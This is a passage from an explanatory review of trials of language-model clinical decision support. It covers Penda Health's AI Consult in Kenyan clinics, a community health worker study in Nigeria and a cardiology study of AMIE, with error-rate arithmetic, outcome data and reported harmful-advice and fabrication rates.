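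Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 943 right and 57 wrong. The doctor knows the answer to 85% of those 57, or about 48, and can repair at most that many. But the doctor also starts out wrong on 15% of the 943, or about 141, and spoils the model's answer each time they refuse to give way. The pair beats the model alone only if

mistakes repaired > right answers spoiled

How many mistakes the doctor must catch therefore depends on how readily they accept a correct answer from the model.

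| How often the doctor accepts the model's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong | Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 questions | Share of the model's 57 mistakes the doctor must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 | 12% |
| 90% | 14 | 25% |
| 80% | 28 | 50% |
| 64.3%, as in the CORA experiment | 51 | 89% |

The last row is impossible because the doctor knows the answer to only 85% of the questions the model misses. If the doctor also kept correct answers as often as the physicians in the CORA experiment did (64.6% of the time), the pair would score about 92.4%, well above the doctor's 85.0% but below the model's 94.3%.

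Assuming that the doctor's and the model's errors are unrelated favors the doctor. In the CORA experiment, physicians knew the answer to only 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong. If that were true here, and the doctor's overall accuracy were still 85.0%, the doctor would know about 30 of the 57 answers that the model got wrong. Even a doctor who accepted 80% of the model's corrections would then have to keep their own answer on more than 80% of those 30 to beat the model.

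When a model is this accurate, a doctor improves the result mainly by choosing carefully when to disagree with it. But the calculation counts every error equally. A doctor who introduced ten harmless errors and caught one emergency the model had missed would lower the score but might still have helped the patients.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record. When an officer finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the text to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red shows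 a warning that the officer must acknowledge, though they can keep their original decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without the tool across 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned about half the officers in each clinic to the tool. The paper's stated total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

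Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that officers made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in roughly 55% without it and 48% with it.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees took part in the analysis, though random assignment and blind grading limit how much that could have influenced the results.

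In the first month, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but never displayed. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users in each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how their response to warnings compared with their peers'. The tool's effect grew after that.

### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

A second study at Penda, run mainly by outside researchers, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

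The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians decided which events counted without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio of 0.77 favored AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

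The AI group had slightly more treatment failures but a favorable odds ratio. This may be because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in very different proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. If patients at some clinics were more likely to have a treatment failure, the raw percentages would partly reflect which clinics people went to. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

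The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic because most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough will recover regardless of what the officer writes down. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

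The control group may also have benefited from using the tool before the trial. Penda's officers had used an earlier version in nearly half of consultations in the summer of 2024, and about half of the officers had the new version until a few days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool triggered fewer red warnings over time, apparently because they learned to avoid the mistakes behind them. If control officers had learned in the same way, that would have reduced the difference between the groups.

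Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI Consult group, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for patients with a fever, incorrect malaria prescriptions or the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

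Officers made limited use of good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those cases involved sound advice, since only 82 of the warnings were neutral or worse.

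Some benefits would also have been hard for the trial to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She says the child would have gone home without the tool. An infant like that might well have seemed fine 14 days later. One story can't show how often this happens, and a tool can also lead officers into mistakes that take just as long to appear.

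### When the advice is harmful

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked at such mistakes in the earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to open themselves. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 115 visits (7.8%) it included something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine. The reviewers rated 37 of these as major safety concerns.

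The officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits. They responded less to the advice overall, changing nothing in 62% of visits. The reviewers judged that the tool had reduced a risk already present in the officer's notes in 118 visits. It therefore introduced a risk in about six visits for every ten in which it reduced one. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The later version worked differently, and its red warnings were unsafe or inappropriate about half as often, though the two reviews didn't grade the same kind of advice.

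### Better notes or better care?

Most of the favorable results from Penda come from physicians reading notes. AI Consult encourages officers to write fuller notes, so a visit can look better on paper without the patient getting better care. A reader also can't tell whether the officer missed a symptom or never asked about it.

A study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, avoided this by having a physician examine every patient too. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers saw 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then saw each patient independently, provided the treatment, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

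After seeing the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

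After getting the model's feedback, the health workers ordered 42 additional tests for anemia and urinary tract infections, and only two came back positive. But they also dropped some unnecessary malaria tests.

For 59 of the patients, doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also compared the plans, using only the written records. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance, so a review of the records alone would have made the model look much more useful. The two groups differed mostly over patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model had suggested more care. The doctors who read the records may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else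 and was unlikely to take the treatment.

The health workers were barely selective about the advice. By the researchers' count, they followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. A physician's plan isn't always right, but the gap should have been larger if the health workers could tell good advice from bad.

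Missing information explained only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health workers', its advice about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that went against the physician's plan.

### Cardiologists with complete files

The most favorable randomized result from 2026 comes from a study of specialists who already had thorough test results. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited disease of the heart muscle. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient's file, one with Google's AMIE and one without. Three experts in these diseases compared the assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

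The experts found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it, or about 14 patients compared with 26. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The experts preferred the assisted assessment for 47% of the patients and the unassisted one for 33%, and had no preference for the rest.

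The cardiologists reported a clinically significant fabrication by AMIE in 6.5% of cases, such as an abnormality that wasn't in the scan report. When a cardiologist questioned that finding, AMIE withdrew it. A doctor and model together need this kind of checking to do better than the model alone. It was easier here because the cardiologists could see the original scans, while AMIE had only the written reports.

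Only nine cardiologists took part, and some of the researchers work for Google. The experts also judged written assessments, so AMIE's thoroughness may have counted in its favor, as the model's did with the readers in Nigeria. But fuller wording alone would not easily halve the number of significant errors. The patients had already received their care, so the trial couldn't measure whether any of them would have been better off.
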